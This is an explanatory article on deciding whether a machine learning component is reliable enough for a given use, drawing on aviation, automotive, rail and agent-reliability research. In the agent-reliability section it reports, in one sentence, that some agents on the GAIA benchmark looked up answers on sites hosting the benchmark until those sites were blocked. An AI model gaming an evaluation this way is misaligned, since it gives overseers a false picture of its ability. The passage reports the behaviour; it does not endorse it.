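# Deciding whether a machine learning component is reliable enough for a given use

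## Why ranking components is easier than calling one good enough

In machine learning, a computer fits a model to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Companies, hospitals and public bodies build these models into larger products. For example, a car may contain a pedestrian detector, a phone app may contain a program that sorts photographs of moles, and an airline's refund desk may use a language model. Somebody then has to decide whether the model is reliable enough for that use. Researchers have well-tried methods for finding which of several models scores best on a common test, but there is no agreed method for making this decision. Some engineers start from the amount of harm that society will tolerate and work out how reliable the model must be. Others compare the model with the people or equipment doing the job today, build whole systems around realistic tasks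 to see what the model has to achieve, or ask reviewers to judge a reasoned argument that the system is safe. All four approaches use the same few concepts, which an ordinary car is enough to introduce.

### One detector in two vehicles

Many new cars brake automatically when a pedestrian steps into the road and the driver does not react. A camera behind the windscreen supplies images, and a trained model marks the pedestrians in them. The model and the processing it needs to run form the *component*. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines the component in much the same way, as the trained model and the data pipeline that prepares its inputs. The *system* is everything that acts together in use, which here includes the component, the conventional software, the radar, the brakes, the driver, and the garage's procedure for realigning the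 camera after fitting a new windscreen.

A *reliability metric* is a number that testers measure on the component. One example is the *miss rate*, the share of pedestrians that the component fails to report; *recall* is the share that it does report. The *operational domain* is the set of conditions in which the maker intends the system to work, such as town streets by day and night, in rain but not in snow. A *requirement* sets a limit on the metric within this domain. For example, the system is acceptable only if the component misses no more than 2 percent of pedestrians closer than 40 metres. The 2 percent is the *acceptance threshold*.

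Ranking two pedestrian detectors takes only a *benchmark*, a fixed dataset and scoring method that anyone can use to test both. If one misses 2 percent of the pedestrians and the other misses 3 percent, the first ranks higher. This comparison doesn't require knowing where a car using the detector will drive.

Whether a 2 percent miss rate is good enough depends on how often pedestrians step out and whether another sensor detects the ones the camera misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pedestrian steps out in front of an inattentive driver once in 10,000 kilometres, the camera misses 2 percent of these pedestrians, and radar catches nine in ten of those. The system then fails to detect a pedestrian at a rate of 1/10,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 per kilometre, or once in five million kilometres. If a warehouse fits the same camera component to a driverless tow truck without radar, in aisles where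 somebody steps out every 10 kilometres, the rate becomes 1/10 × 0.02, or once in 500 kilometres. That is ten thousand times as often, even though the component is the same and still beats one with a 3 percent miss rate in both vehicles.

Exposure and safeguards account for that factor. Severity matters too, since a tow truck at walking pace may bruise someone where a car would kill. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines *safety risk* as a function of how often harm occurs and how bad it is, and *tolerable risk* as the level that society accepts in a given context. For example, an aircraft has one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in military service. That level comes out of a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and engineers cannot determine it by testing the aircraft or the detector.

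Calling a component good enough also requires evidence that its measured error rate will hold in use. The tow-truck calculation assumes that a miss rate measured on street photographs holds in a dim warehouse. The 2 percent can be wrong there, even if the model hasn't changed, because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data developers used to build or test a component and the data it receives in use.

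Testing practice leans heavily towards accuracy, which can be measured without knowing how a component will be used. Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties they usually test, or ought to, and received 128 answers. Accuracy made up about 19 percent of them, and the next most common properties, including response time and bias, made up about 6 percent each. The survey was small and by invitation, so the percentages are rough. One cause Lewis and colleagues point to is that in many organisations nobody passes the system's requirements on to the people who train the model.

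### Five metrics and 500 image models

A single metric describes reliability only partly. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues at Stanford University used five in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023). They assessed 234 published image classifiers and trained 287 more, for three tasks: naming the species in wildlife-camera pictures (182 labels), naming the land use in satellite pictures (62 labels), and spotting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes in microscope pictures. The models are now mainly of historical interest, but the relations among their scores are still worth studying.

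CSET, the Georgetown University policy centre that funded the work, explains the five metrics in a summary, using a tumour classifier as the example. *In-distribution accuracy* is the share of correct answers on new images from the same source as the training data, such as the same type of scanner. *Distribution-shift robustness* is how much of that accuracy remains on images from another source, such as another hospital's scanner. The Stanford team divided the accuracy on each of three shifted datasets by the in-distribution accuracy and averaged the three ratios, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy. *Adversarial robustness* is a similar ratio for images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors; here the attacker could change each colour value by at most 3 steps out of 255.

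*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual success. If a well-calibrated model gives each of many images a 1 percent chance of containing a tumour, about 1 percent of them contain one. To measure calibration, the team sorted predictions into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. They divided this average by 0.5, the gap for a yes-or-no classifier that is always certain and right half the time, and subtracted the result from 1. They then averaged the scores for the original and the shifted data. *Out-of-distribution detection* is the ability to flag an input that lies outside what the model can handle, such as a new type of tumour. Its score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image of this kind receives a higher alarm value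 than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5. The overall "holistic reliability" score is a weighted average of the five scores, and the team gave each a weight of one fifth.

Several of these definitions leave the place of use out of the score, which makes components easier to compare but makes the score awkward to use for anything else. A model whose accuracy falls from 60 to 57 percent at a new hospital scores 0.95 on distribution-shift robustness, while a model that falls from 90 to 81 percent scores 0.90, although it is right far more often at that hospital. Likewise, the team chose the AUROC to avoid setting an alarm threshold, which would have required deciding how many false alarms a particular user can tolerate.

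Corso and his co-authors then asked how far one metric goes along with another. They sorted the models into seven families by training method, subtracted each family's average, and computed R-squared for every pair of metrics, that is, the share of the variation in one that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Most values were below 0.2. There were exceptions:

- Distribution-shift robustness and calibration rose together on all three tasks, mainly among models that developers had first trained on large general datasets and then adapted.
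- In-distribution accuracy and adversarial robustness had a weak negative relation.
- On the satellite task, out-of-distribution detection went along with several other metrics.
- On the cancer task, accuracy and calibration were related.

Part of this independence comes from how the team set up the comparison. Dividing by in-distribution accuracy removes a known link, since raw accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data had a clear linear relationship for the wildlife and satellite tasks. Subtracting family averages removes another, because some methods improved several metrics at once. Combining several models into one raised the best overall score by 0.12 on average across the tasks, and adapting a large pre-trained model raised it by about 0.08. The result is therefore limited to models made in similar ways, among which a good score on one metric, such as accuracy, is poor evidence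 for a good score on another. CSET extends this point to real-world performance, which is itself an unmeasured metric and may not improve when the measured ones do.

Corso and colleagues considered including acceptance thresholds in their study but left them out because acceptable values depend on context. Aviation can require failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour, while medicine tolerates far higher rates where the alternative is also risky. The researchers write that comparing models is "straightforward" but determining when a model is reliable enough is difficult, and they propose realistic challenge problems for whole systems to help with this.

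### When the order depends on the weights

"Straightforward" holds for one metric at a time. With five, somebody has to choose weights, and the choice can turn the ranking round. Take two invented models with these scores:

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Distribution-shift robustness | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.20 | 0.50 |
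| Calibration | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Out-of-distribution detection | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Average without adversarial robustness | 0.825 | 0.788 |

With equal weights, B wins. A radiology department where nobody tampers with the images might reasonably give adversarial robustness no weight, and then A wins. If the other four metrics share the remaining weight equally, B wins once adversarial robustness counts for more than one ninth of the total. A company that filters uploaded pictures, and has users who try to get past the filter, would have good reason to set the weight well above that. One model ranks higher under every set of positive weights only if it is at least as good as the other on every metric and better on some. The low R-squared values suggest that buyers should not count on finding such a model.

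*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) says that publishing the five scores separately is more transparent, but that someone still weighs the metrics against each other when setting stricter thresholds for some than for others.

Even a single metric can rank a useless component first. The same legal and technical analysis, written about the EU AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate level of accuracy", begins with a skin cancer app whose makers claim 99.8 percent accuracy in detecting melanoma. If 0.2 percent of the people who use such an app have melanoma, that is 200 out of 100,000 users. A detector that always answers "no" would be right about the other 99,800, making it 99.8 percent accurate even though it misses all 200 cases.

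Another detector finds 90 percent of the melanomas and wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy users, so it catches 180 of the 200 cases and raises 4,990 false alarms. It classifies 94,990 of the 100,000 users correctly. Its accuracy is therefore about 95 percent, which is lower than that of the detector that does nothing, but its recall is 90 percent rather than zero. Its *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, is 180 out of 5,170, or about 3.5 percent.

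Accuracy gives the wrong order here because it counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. One could instead count each missed melanoma as U false alarms. The always-"no" detector's errors then add up to 200U false alarms and the working detector's to 20U + 4,990, so the working detector is better once U exceeds about 28. Most people would probably set U higher than that. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the existence of such a factor is itself a contested moral assumption, since it weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. Even a satisfactory U would show only which detector is better. Whether a clinic should adopt that detector depends on whether dermatologists can examine 5,170 people to find 180 cancers, and on what happens to the 20 people whom the app has wrongly reassured.

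### 97 percent and one in a billion

People often illustrate the gap between machine learning and safety engineering by comparing two percentages. In its summary, the National Academies committee gives 97.0 percent as the accuracy of the best image classifier on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and 10⁻⁹ as a common baseline error rate for a safety-critical system, which is equivalent to 99.9999999 percent accuracy. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, says in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, while safety engineers want error rates of 10⁻⁹.

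The error rates 0.03 and 0.000000001 probably have different units, so the 30-million-fold difference between them is not very meaningful. The 97 percent is a share of images. The committee gives no unit for its 10⁻⁹, but the number is usually used in aviation, where it is a rate per flight hour and applies to catastrophic failures of the aircraft, not to every wrong output of one part.

Converting an error rate per image into a rate of catastrophic failure per hour requires facts about the system. A camera that delivers 10 images a second delivers 36,000 an hour. If every error caused a catastrophe, meeting 10⁻⁹ per hour would require an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image, and the real gap would be far larger than 30 million. In practice, most errors don't cause a catastrophe. The object may be a tree beside the runway, the model may get the next image right, or a second sensor may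 catch the mistake, and each of these makes the gap smaller. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so if the model gets one wrong, it may well get the next fifty wrong too. Estimating the net effect requires a description of the aircraft.

The 97 percent figure also needs careful reading. The committee took it from a 2019 paper, and it most likely counts an answer as correct when the right label is among the model's five best guesses; Corso and his co-authors cite 90.94 percent as a record from 2022. The figure is also an average. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, also on the committee, told the same webinar that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where a machine could hit a pedestrian or a worker.

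None of this overturns the committee's practical conclusion that existing machine learning methods cannot close the gap by themselves, so engineers have to design systems that reach the target even though the component does not. They might add radar and lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) for when the camera fails, or have the component report its own uncertainty so that the car can slow down. National Academies reviewers also found that machine learning researchers had concentrated almost entirely on components in isolation, so much of the knowledge these designs need has yet to be gathered.

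### Accuracy and reliability in language-model agents

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, while an *agent* is a language model with software that lets it take a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or changing a booking. An agent's success rate doesn't by itself show whether it is fit for use, for the further reason that the same agent can succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next.

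*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, February 2026) measured how reliable AI agents are, and was later extended to 15 models, the newest from May 2026. The researchers used two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 general research tasks, and the airline part of τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran every task five times under the same conditions, then again with reworded instructions, with simulated technical faults and with altered data formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. Twelve metrics summarise the results under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether confidence matches success) and safety (how often an agent breaks rules, and how badly).

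One of these metrics, outcome consistency, equals (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

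In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent across the 15 agents, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. One agent completes 27.6 percent of its tasks and scores 0.76 on reliability, while another completes 52.8 percent and scores 0.73. The most accurate agent ranks third on reliability, behind agents with 79.0 and 74.6 percent accuracy. Rabanser and his co-authors conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

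The conclusion needs some qualification because the accuracy and reliability scales are not comparable. Even the weakest agent, which fails five tasks in six, scores 0.69 for reliability. The overall reliability score also tracks accuracy closely, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents in the tracker. Some of that correlation is built in, since an agent that always reports full confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

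The separate metrics diverge much more. The agent with 16.7 percent accuracy and one with 71.1 percent have the same consistency score, 0.72. The most accurate agent has an AUROC of 0.54 for telling its own successes from its failures, which is close to chance. The least accurate agent scores slightly higher, at 0.57. If a company let the most accurate agent work alone whenever it was confident and sent the other cases to staff, it would gain almost nothing from dividing the work this way, and it could not have predicted this from the agent's success rate.

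The study also shows that even a ranking takes a lot of care. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. Princeton University reports that some agents working on GAIA looked up the answers on websites that host the benchmark, until the team blocked those sites. The two benchmarks are also a narrow sample of what agents do, and the team tried only one set of surrounding software on each.

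Rabanser and colleagues use the word "reliability" carefully. In engineering, it means the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. For an agent that may receive any request and open any web page, nobody has yet specified what counts as a failure, which demands will arise, or which conditions apply. Benchmark scores lack the same information, and Rabanser and colleagues offer their metrics as a working substitute until someone supplies it.

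In *New Paper*, an essay on the study, team members Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider the objection that perhaps none of this matters once accuracy is high enough. They answer that high-stakes autonomous work would require 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it, though they say time may overturn that judgement. For less demanding work, the requirement depends on whether a person checks the agent's results. In the study's own example, an agent succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest. The team says it may be a useful assistant if a person checks each result, but would call it unacceptable otherwise. If the agent handled a thousand refund requests a day, a clerk checking them would have a hundred errors to catch, and without the clerk all hundred would reach customers.

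## Working down from a tolerable level of harm

A company can decide for itself how many wrong refunds it will tolerate. In civil aviation, regulators set limits on how often many kinds of failure may happen. Engineers start from such a limit and divide it among the parts of the system until they reach a failure rate that the developers of a single component can test. That rate becomes the component's acceptance threshold, and it is justified by the regulators' limit.

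The main argument for deriving a reliability target from a tolerable level of harm is that the target then has a stated reason. If a team copies a 90 percent recall target for a vehicle's camera system from a benchmark, nobody can say what would go wrong at 85 percent. If the team calculates the target from a tolerable accident rate, it can recalculate when the vehicle gets a second sensor or a lower top speed. The calculation also separates disagreements about values, such as what accident rate is tolerable, from disagreements about engineering, such as how much of that rate to allot to the camera.

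Working down can also show that a mediocre component is good enough. The National Academies committee describes the accuracy target as a trade-off among the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design.

### Severity classes and fault trees

The work begins with a *hazard analysis*, in which engineers list what could go wrong, what would cause it and what would follow. In aviation, they list *failure conditions*, such as "no alert when there should be one", and assign each a severity class based on its worst credible effect. Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* lists five classes: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be, a principle that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) restates in its 2024 guidance on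 machine learning.

A *safety objective* is a numerical limit on how often a failure condition may occur. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a limit of once in 1,000 flight hours, on average, for a minor failure condition, which slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's work. The limit for catastrophic failures, once in a billion flight hours, is a million times stricter.

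The class of a failure depends on how the model is used. Schumann's example is a program that reads the signs beside runways and taxiways. A failure is minor if the program only announces the signs to a pilot who is in full control, and major if it also makes emergency stops. On an aircraft that taxis by itself, the same failure is hazardous or catastrophic. The class also determines how rigorous the development process has to be.

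Engineers work down from the aircraft to a component by drawing a *fault tree*. The failure condition is at the top, and its possible causes branch out below it, connected by logical gates. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so small probabilities roughly add. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, so their probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. The fault tree for the car that misses a pedestrian only when both its camera and its radar fail has an AND gate, which is why the miss rate fell from 0.02 to 0.002.

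Engineers can read the tree upwards, to check that the failure rates of the parts stay within the objective, or downwards, to divide the objective among the parts as a budget. The tree limits how they can divide it but does not dictate each part's share. If two parts sit under an OR gate with a budget of 10 failures in 10,000 flights, a split of 5 and 5 is as valid as a split of 9 and 1. A sensible team would give the larger share to the part that is harder to improve.

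### A budget of one missed sign in 5,000

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, applies the method to an aircraft emergency braking system. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) analysed the same system a year earlier in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. A camera on the aircraft films the way ahead, a neural network checks the images for "No Entry" signs, and a controller alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches a prohibited area. The controller can also brake, but Pai considers only the alert. A failure of the alert is minor, because the pilot is supposed to see the sign anyway and the alert helps mainly when the pilot is distracted.

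In the fault tree, the alert can malfunction because of the warning display, other hardware, the controller or the learned component. Pai keeps the earlier team's allowance of 4 component failures in 10,000 flights and halves it because an average flight passes two such signs. This leaves 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations, or one in 5,000.

Pai also corrects the earlier tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. An alert can fail to come even when all the equipment is working normally. Learned components usually fail this way, so a tree that covers only broken equipment would miss most of the risk.

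The component has to recognise the sign early enough for the aircraft to stop, from a distance of at most 85 metres, but it doesn't have to do so in every image. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the 3 seconds the pilot needs to react and another 20 while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for recognising the sign. The design allows for 12 images in that time. The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12, in any order, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more.

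If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the number of missed images follows a binomial distribution:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed over m = 7, 8, …, 12

Here C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose which m of the 12 images are misses. With p = 0.1, the term for seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047, and the remaining terms bring the total to 0.000050. A system using a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would therefore miss one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the rate the budget allows.

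Solving the formula for the budget gives a limiting miss rate of about 0.124 per image. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which is the same as a recall of 0.9, to leave a margin for the difference between the miss rate in a test and the true one. The margin also determines the size of the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number n of independent samples that keeps the measured rate within a tolerance ε of the true rate, except with probability δ:

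n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets the tolerance ε at 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and sets δ at 0.001. The test then needs 26,393 independent images. Halving the tolerance would quadruple that number. The inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of the data. Pai notes that other methods could justify a smaller test if their assumptions hold.

### Why two analyses of one system disagree

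Dmitriev and colleagues had reached a looser requirement for the same system. They allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image and needed only 5 detections out of 12. Most of the difference comes from the confirmation rule. When 5 detections are enough, the network may miss seven images instead of six, and the binomial formula then permits a miss rate of about 0.173. (Pai reads 0.177 from a graph.)

Something else must explain the gap between that and 0.19. According to Pai, the earlier team used a Poisson distribution, gave little justification for it, and acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. In the binomial formula, a miss rate of 0.19 with 5 detections gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the budget. But 4 in 10,000 is also the allowance for a whole flight before the halving, so the two analyses may also differ in how they applied the budget.

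A rule that needs fewer detections is easier for the network to satisfy, but it also makes false alarms more likely. The table below uses the same formula and an invented rate of one false detection in every ten images that show no sign.

| Detections needed, out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image within the budget | False confirmations per 10,000 sign-free windows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.173 | 43 |
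| 6 | 0.124 | 5.4 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.5 |

Pai's derivation leaves out false detections. It assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign, and it covers only approaches where a sign is present. A network that reported a sign in every image would therefore meet all the resulting limits on misses. Pai says this omission makes the requirements too optimistic and plans to add false detections.

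### When all twelve images fail together

The binomial formula assumes that misses on different images are independent, but the 12 images come from little more than a second of video and are nearly identical. The network's output depends only on the current image, so if the images were identical, it would either detect the sign in all of them or miss it in all of them. A miss rate of 0.1 per image would then be a miss rate of 0.1 per taxi operation, which is 500 times the budget.

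Real approaches lie between the two extremes, but very little dependence is enough to use up the budget. Suppose that one sign in 1,000 is so worn or so badly backlit that the network never recognises it. Those signs alone cause 10 misses in 10,000 operations, five times the budget. Yet they raise the average miss rate per image only from 0.1 to 0.1009, an increase that the test with 26,393 images could not detect because its tolerance is 0.012.

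Pai concedes that the images are not independent but replies that the binomial model is used to set the requirements, not to verify them. The requirements still include the original one, fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations, and Pai insists that testers check the component against all of them with realistic, correlated images. A network with clustered errors would then fail the per-operation requirement even if it passed at the per-image level.

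This reply justifies keeping the list but leaves much less reason to accept the figure of 0.1. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", and that they are the minimum because random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. The first argument holds only if the errors are independent. The network that never recognises worn signs can meet the per-image figure and still fail the safety objective.

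A miss rate of 0.1 per image is not necessary either. Imagine a network that always misses the first five images, while the sign is still small, and detects the sign in the other seven. Its miss rate is 0.42 per image, but it never misses a sign. The 0.1 is best treated as a target for designers, who need a number to aim for before they have a network to test. The claim that the system is safe has to be based on tests of a large number of whole approaches to many different signs.

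### Bounding the sequences that cause a crash

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a template for part of a safety case for automated driving. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and this part connects crashes to the errors of a perception component. The method starts from harmful sequences of errors rather than from single images. Its central concept is the *hazardous misperception pattern*, which pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it.

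For each pattern, engineers put upper bounds on the probabilities that the scenario occurs, that the errors occur during it, and that a crash follows, then multiply the three bounds. The sum of these products over all listed patterns, plus an allowance for unlisted ones, must stay within the component's budget. For the unlisted patterns, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US government catalogue of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6 percent could be a basis for the allowance if crashes by human drivers are a fair guide to crashes by automated drivers.

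Their worked example is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. A laser-based detector delivers ten frames a second, and tracking software keeps an object in memory through up to nine consecutive misses. Using physics and simulation, the researchers found that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, and a crash is therefore possible only if the detector misses the vehicle in at least 14 of them. To be on the safe side, the calculation counts every sequence with at least 14 misses as a crash, including harmless ones such as two separate runs of nine misses, which the tracker would bridge.

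In the test data, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2 percent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 percent of 67 frames with crowded scenes. The team added a margin for sampling error, which raised these rates to 6.7 and 11 percent. The binomial formula then gives a bound of about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes are rare and the detector did slightly better in them, but they account for almost nine tenths of the bound because the small sample forces a wide margin. A few hundred more crowded frames would therefore improve the safety argument more than a better detector would.

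The researchers assume one approach every 500 metres and arrive at a final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. The figure looks small because it applies to a single frame, or a tenth of a second of driving. One dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches, with an approach every 500 metres, means one crash in about 5,000 kilometres. The actual rate should be lower because several steps are deliberately pessimistic, and the example is a demonstration with only one pattern. Even so, the bound would not justify putting a car on the road.

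The template improves on an ordinary recall score because it counts only the errors that matter, such as missing a vehicle directly ahead but not one in a side street. Dependent errors are still a problem, since the example again multiplies probabilities as if frames were independent. Salay and colleagues say that this is reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where a detector that misses the car in one frame will probably miss it in every later frame too. If the detector never recognised one stopped vehicle in 1,000, the miss rate from those vehicles alone would be ten times the bound of one in 10,000.

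The template lets engineers deal with this by dividing a scenario by the conditions that affect perception and using a different formula for each. Rain, for instance, may disturb each frame separately, while a car's reflective paint disturbs all of them. Somebody still has to think of the conditions, and Salay and colleagues recommend a checklist method for going through the stages of computer vision and considering how each could go wrong. Its value depends on what the people using it can foresee.

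### From a lane departure to a recall figure

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, follow the chain further down, to numbers that a machine learning team could use directly. Working at the University of York, they chose a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second, about 112 km/h. A camera and a learned component find the lane markings, a tracker estimates the car's sideways position, and a controller steers. The requirements run from the whole system to the model:

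- **System:** the car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
- **Perception:** the error in the sideways position does not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The tracker may extrapolate from old markings for at most 0.94 seconds.
- **Component:** limits apply to false markings, missed markings and the length of a run without detections.
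- **Model:** accuracy is at least 0.889, recall is above 0.910 and precision is above 0.995.

The team records a justification for every step, so a reviewer can trace the recall figure back to the hazard it guards against and see which steps are weak. To allow for errors that persist from frame to frame, the team assumes that the probability of failure grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame. Over 143 frames, this gives an error rate of at most 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then lower the requirement to 0.889, arguing that other parts of the system offer protection and that offline validation supports the lower figure.

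The lower figure permits about four times as many errors. The reasons may be good, but the paper gives them in one sentence and leaves the full derivations to later work. The recall and precision thresholds are still based on the stricter error rate of 0.027, so the model's three numbers do not all come from the same assumptions. This step in the chain depends on the engineers' judgement, even though the result is given to three decimal places.

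Shahbeigi and colleagues are clearer than Pai about errors that repeat. They write that if a certain input or a gap in the training data triggers a failure, the failure can persist with certainty until somebody removes the cause, and no probabilistic guarantee covers it. Any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, and the team must go back through the safety process. Under this rule, the worn signs in the runway example would be a defect to correct, regardless of their effect on the average.

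They also require the model to meet its thresholds in each part of the operational domain instead of on average, so that good results in sunshine cannot make up for poor results in rain. Engineers begin with one set of conditions, such as a sunny highway, then add rain and other variations one at a time until the parts cover the whole domain. They leave out conditions that don't affect the model, such as air temperature, and record what they left out.

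### Probabilities for software

Aviation engineers object in principle to these calculations. Their guidance for conventional software deliberately avoids failure probabilities because a program, unlike hardware, doesn't wear out or break at random. It does the same thing every time it receives the same input, and it is either correct or not. EASA explains that safety assessments usually treat only hardware as subject to random failure, and rely on a disciplined development process to keep software errors to an acceptable minimum. On this view, engineers should not assign a neural network a failure probability in a fault tree.

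Pai's answer is that the randomness lies in the inputs. A trained network is as deterministic as any other program, but nobody knows which image will arrive next. Its failure probability is the total probability of all the inputs that it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x for which the output is incorrect

The definition of failure probability is sound, and it could also be applied to conventional software. In practice, though, programmers expect to find and correct the errors in conventional software, whereas developers of a neural network accept from the start that some errors will remain, often in measurable numbers. The definition also allows for distribution shift. If an airport replaces its signs, the failure probability changes even though the network has not.

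Regulators and standards bodies are moving towards Pai's position but have not quite given up the old one. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA expects a learned component's metrics to give a conservative estimate of how probable its failures are. It also admits that it is difficult to connect probabilities in machine learning with safety analysis.

Both positions appear in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft aviation standard for machine learning. One slide describes a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. The draft keeps the hazard analysis and excludes components whose failure would be classed as worse than "major". EUROCAE, the European body developing the standard with SAE, still lists it as a draft, with a target publication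 date of 31 December 2026.

### What engineers said about breaking requirements down

A more practical objection is that the people who are supposed to do these derivations have found them very hard. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 specialists from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. Participants in all seven group interviews discussed the breakdown of requirements. One described the textbook procedure, which starts from a top requirement, such as no more than one collision in a billion hours, and divides it among the parts of the system. Another rejected the classical approach for automated cars because "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements", and expected to start with a rough set of requirements and discover the rest by testing on the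 road.

Other interviewees thought it necessary but difficult to connect top-level requirements to perception performance, and one said the work has to go both up and down the hierarchy. The interviews covered a small group, recruited largely through the Swedish car industry, before the aviation and York derivations existed. They don't show that such derivations are impossible, and the later work answers part of the complaint. Pai derives a miss rate and a number of test images from a safety objective, and the York team derives recall and precision from a lane departure.

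But both worked on narrow tasks with one kind of object to find, and neither reached the level the interviewees found hardest. One interviewee said that a functional requirement gives a rough idea of how accurate the system needs to be, but not of how precisely people have to label the training images. Shahbeigi and colleagues list data requirements as future work.

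## Comparing with the people or system doing the job now

For many jobs, such as reading mammograms or watching a railway line for obstacles, engineers have no agreed limit on failures to use as a safety objective. They can instead take the performance of whoever does the job now as the threshold. If the public already accepts the risk from human train drivers, a machine that is no more dangerous should be acceptable too.

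European rail law allows this kind of comparison. A company can justify a new system by following codes of practice, by estimating its risk explicitly, or by comparing it with a *reference system*, one that has proved acceptably safe in use. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) argues that a human driver can be the reference system for a computer that looks for obstacles. The law requires the two systems to have similar functions, interfaces and operating conditions, and the paper reports a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to an eye.

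A comparison also includes the harm of not deploying. Tagiew and Balaji cite accident data from one European region in which train drivers avoided about 28 percent of collisions in good visibility (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40) and 12 percent in all conditions. If a regulator required a machine to avoid 90 percent, one that avoided 60 percent would fail, and trains would keep running with drivers who avoid 28 percent. In medicine, waiting also does harm because there are too few people to do the work. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, put the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30 percent.

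Finally, researchers can test the comparison directly by counting missed cancers under both arrangements. They then don't need the assumption in the runway example that errors on successive images are independent. This works best when failures are fairly common. Fatal crashes are so rare that robotaxi companies need a great deal of driving before they can compare their records with those of human drivers.

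### The margin decides how much worse is acceptable

The usual tool is a *non-inferiority test*, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the current one. Before the test, they fix a margin δ, the largest increase in the error rate they would accept. Afterwards they calculate the difference d between the new error rate and the current one, with a 95 percent confidence interval. They accept the new practice only if the upper end of the interval lies below δ. For two separate groups of n cases each, the upper end is approximately

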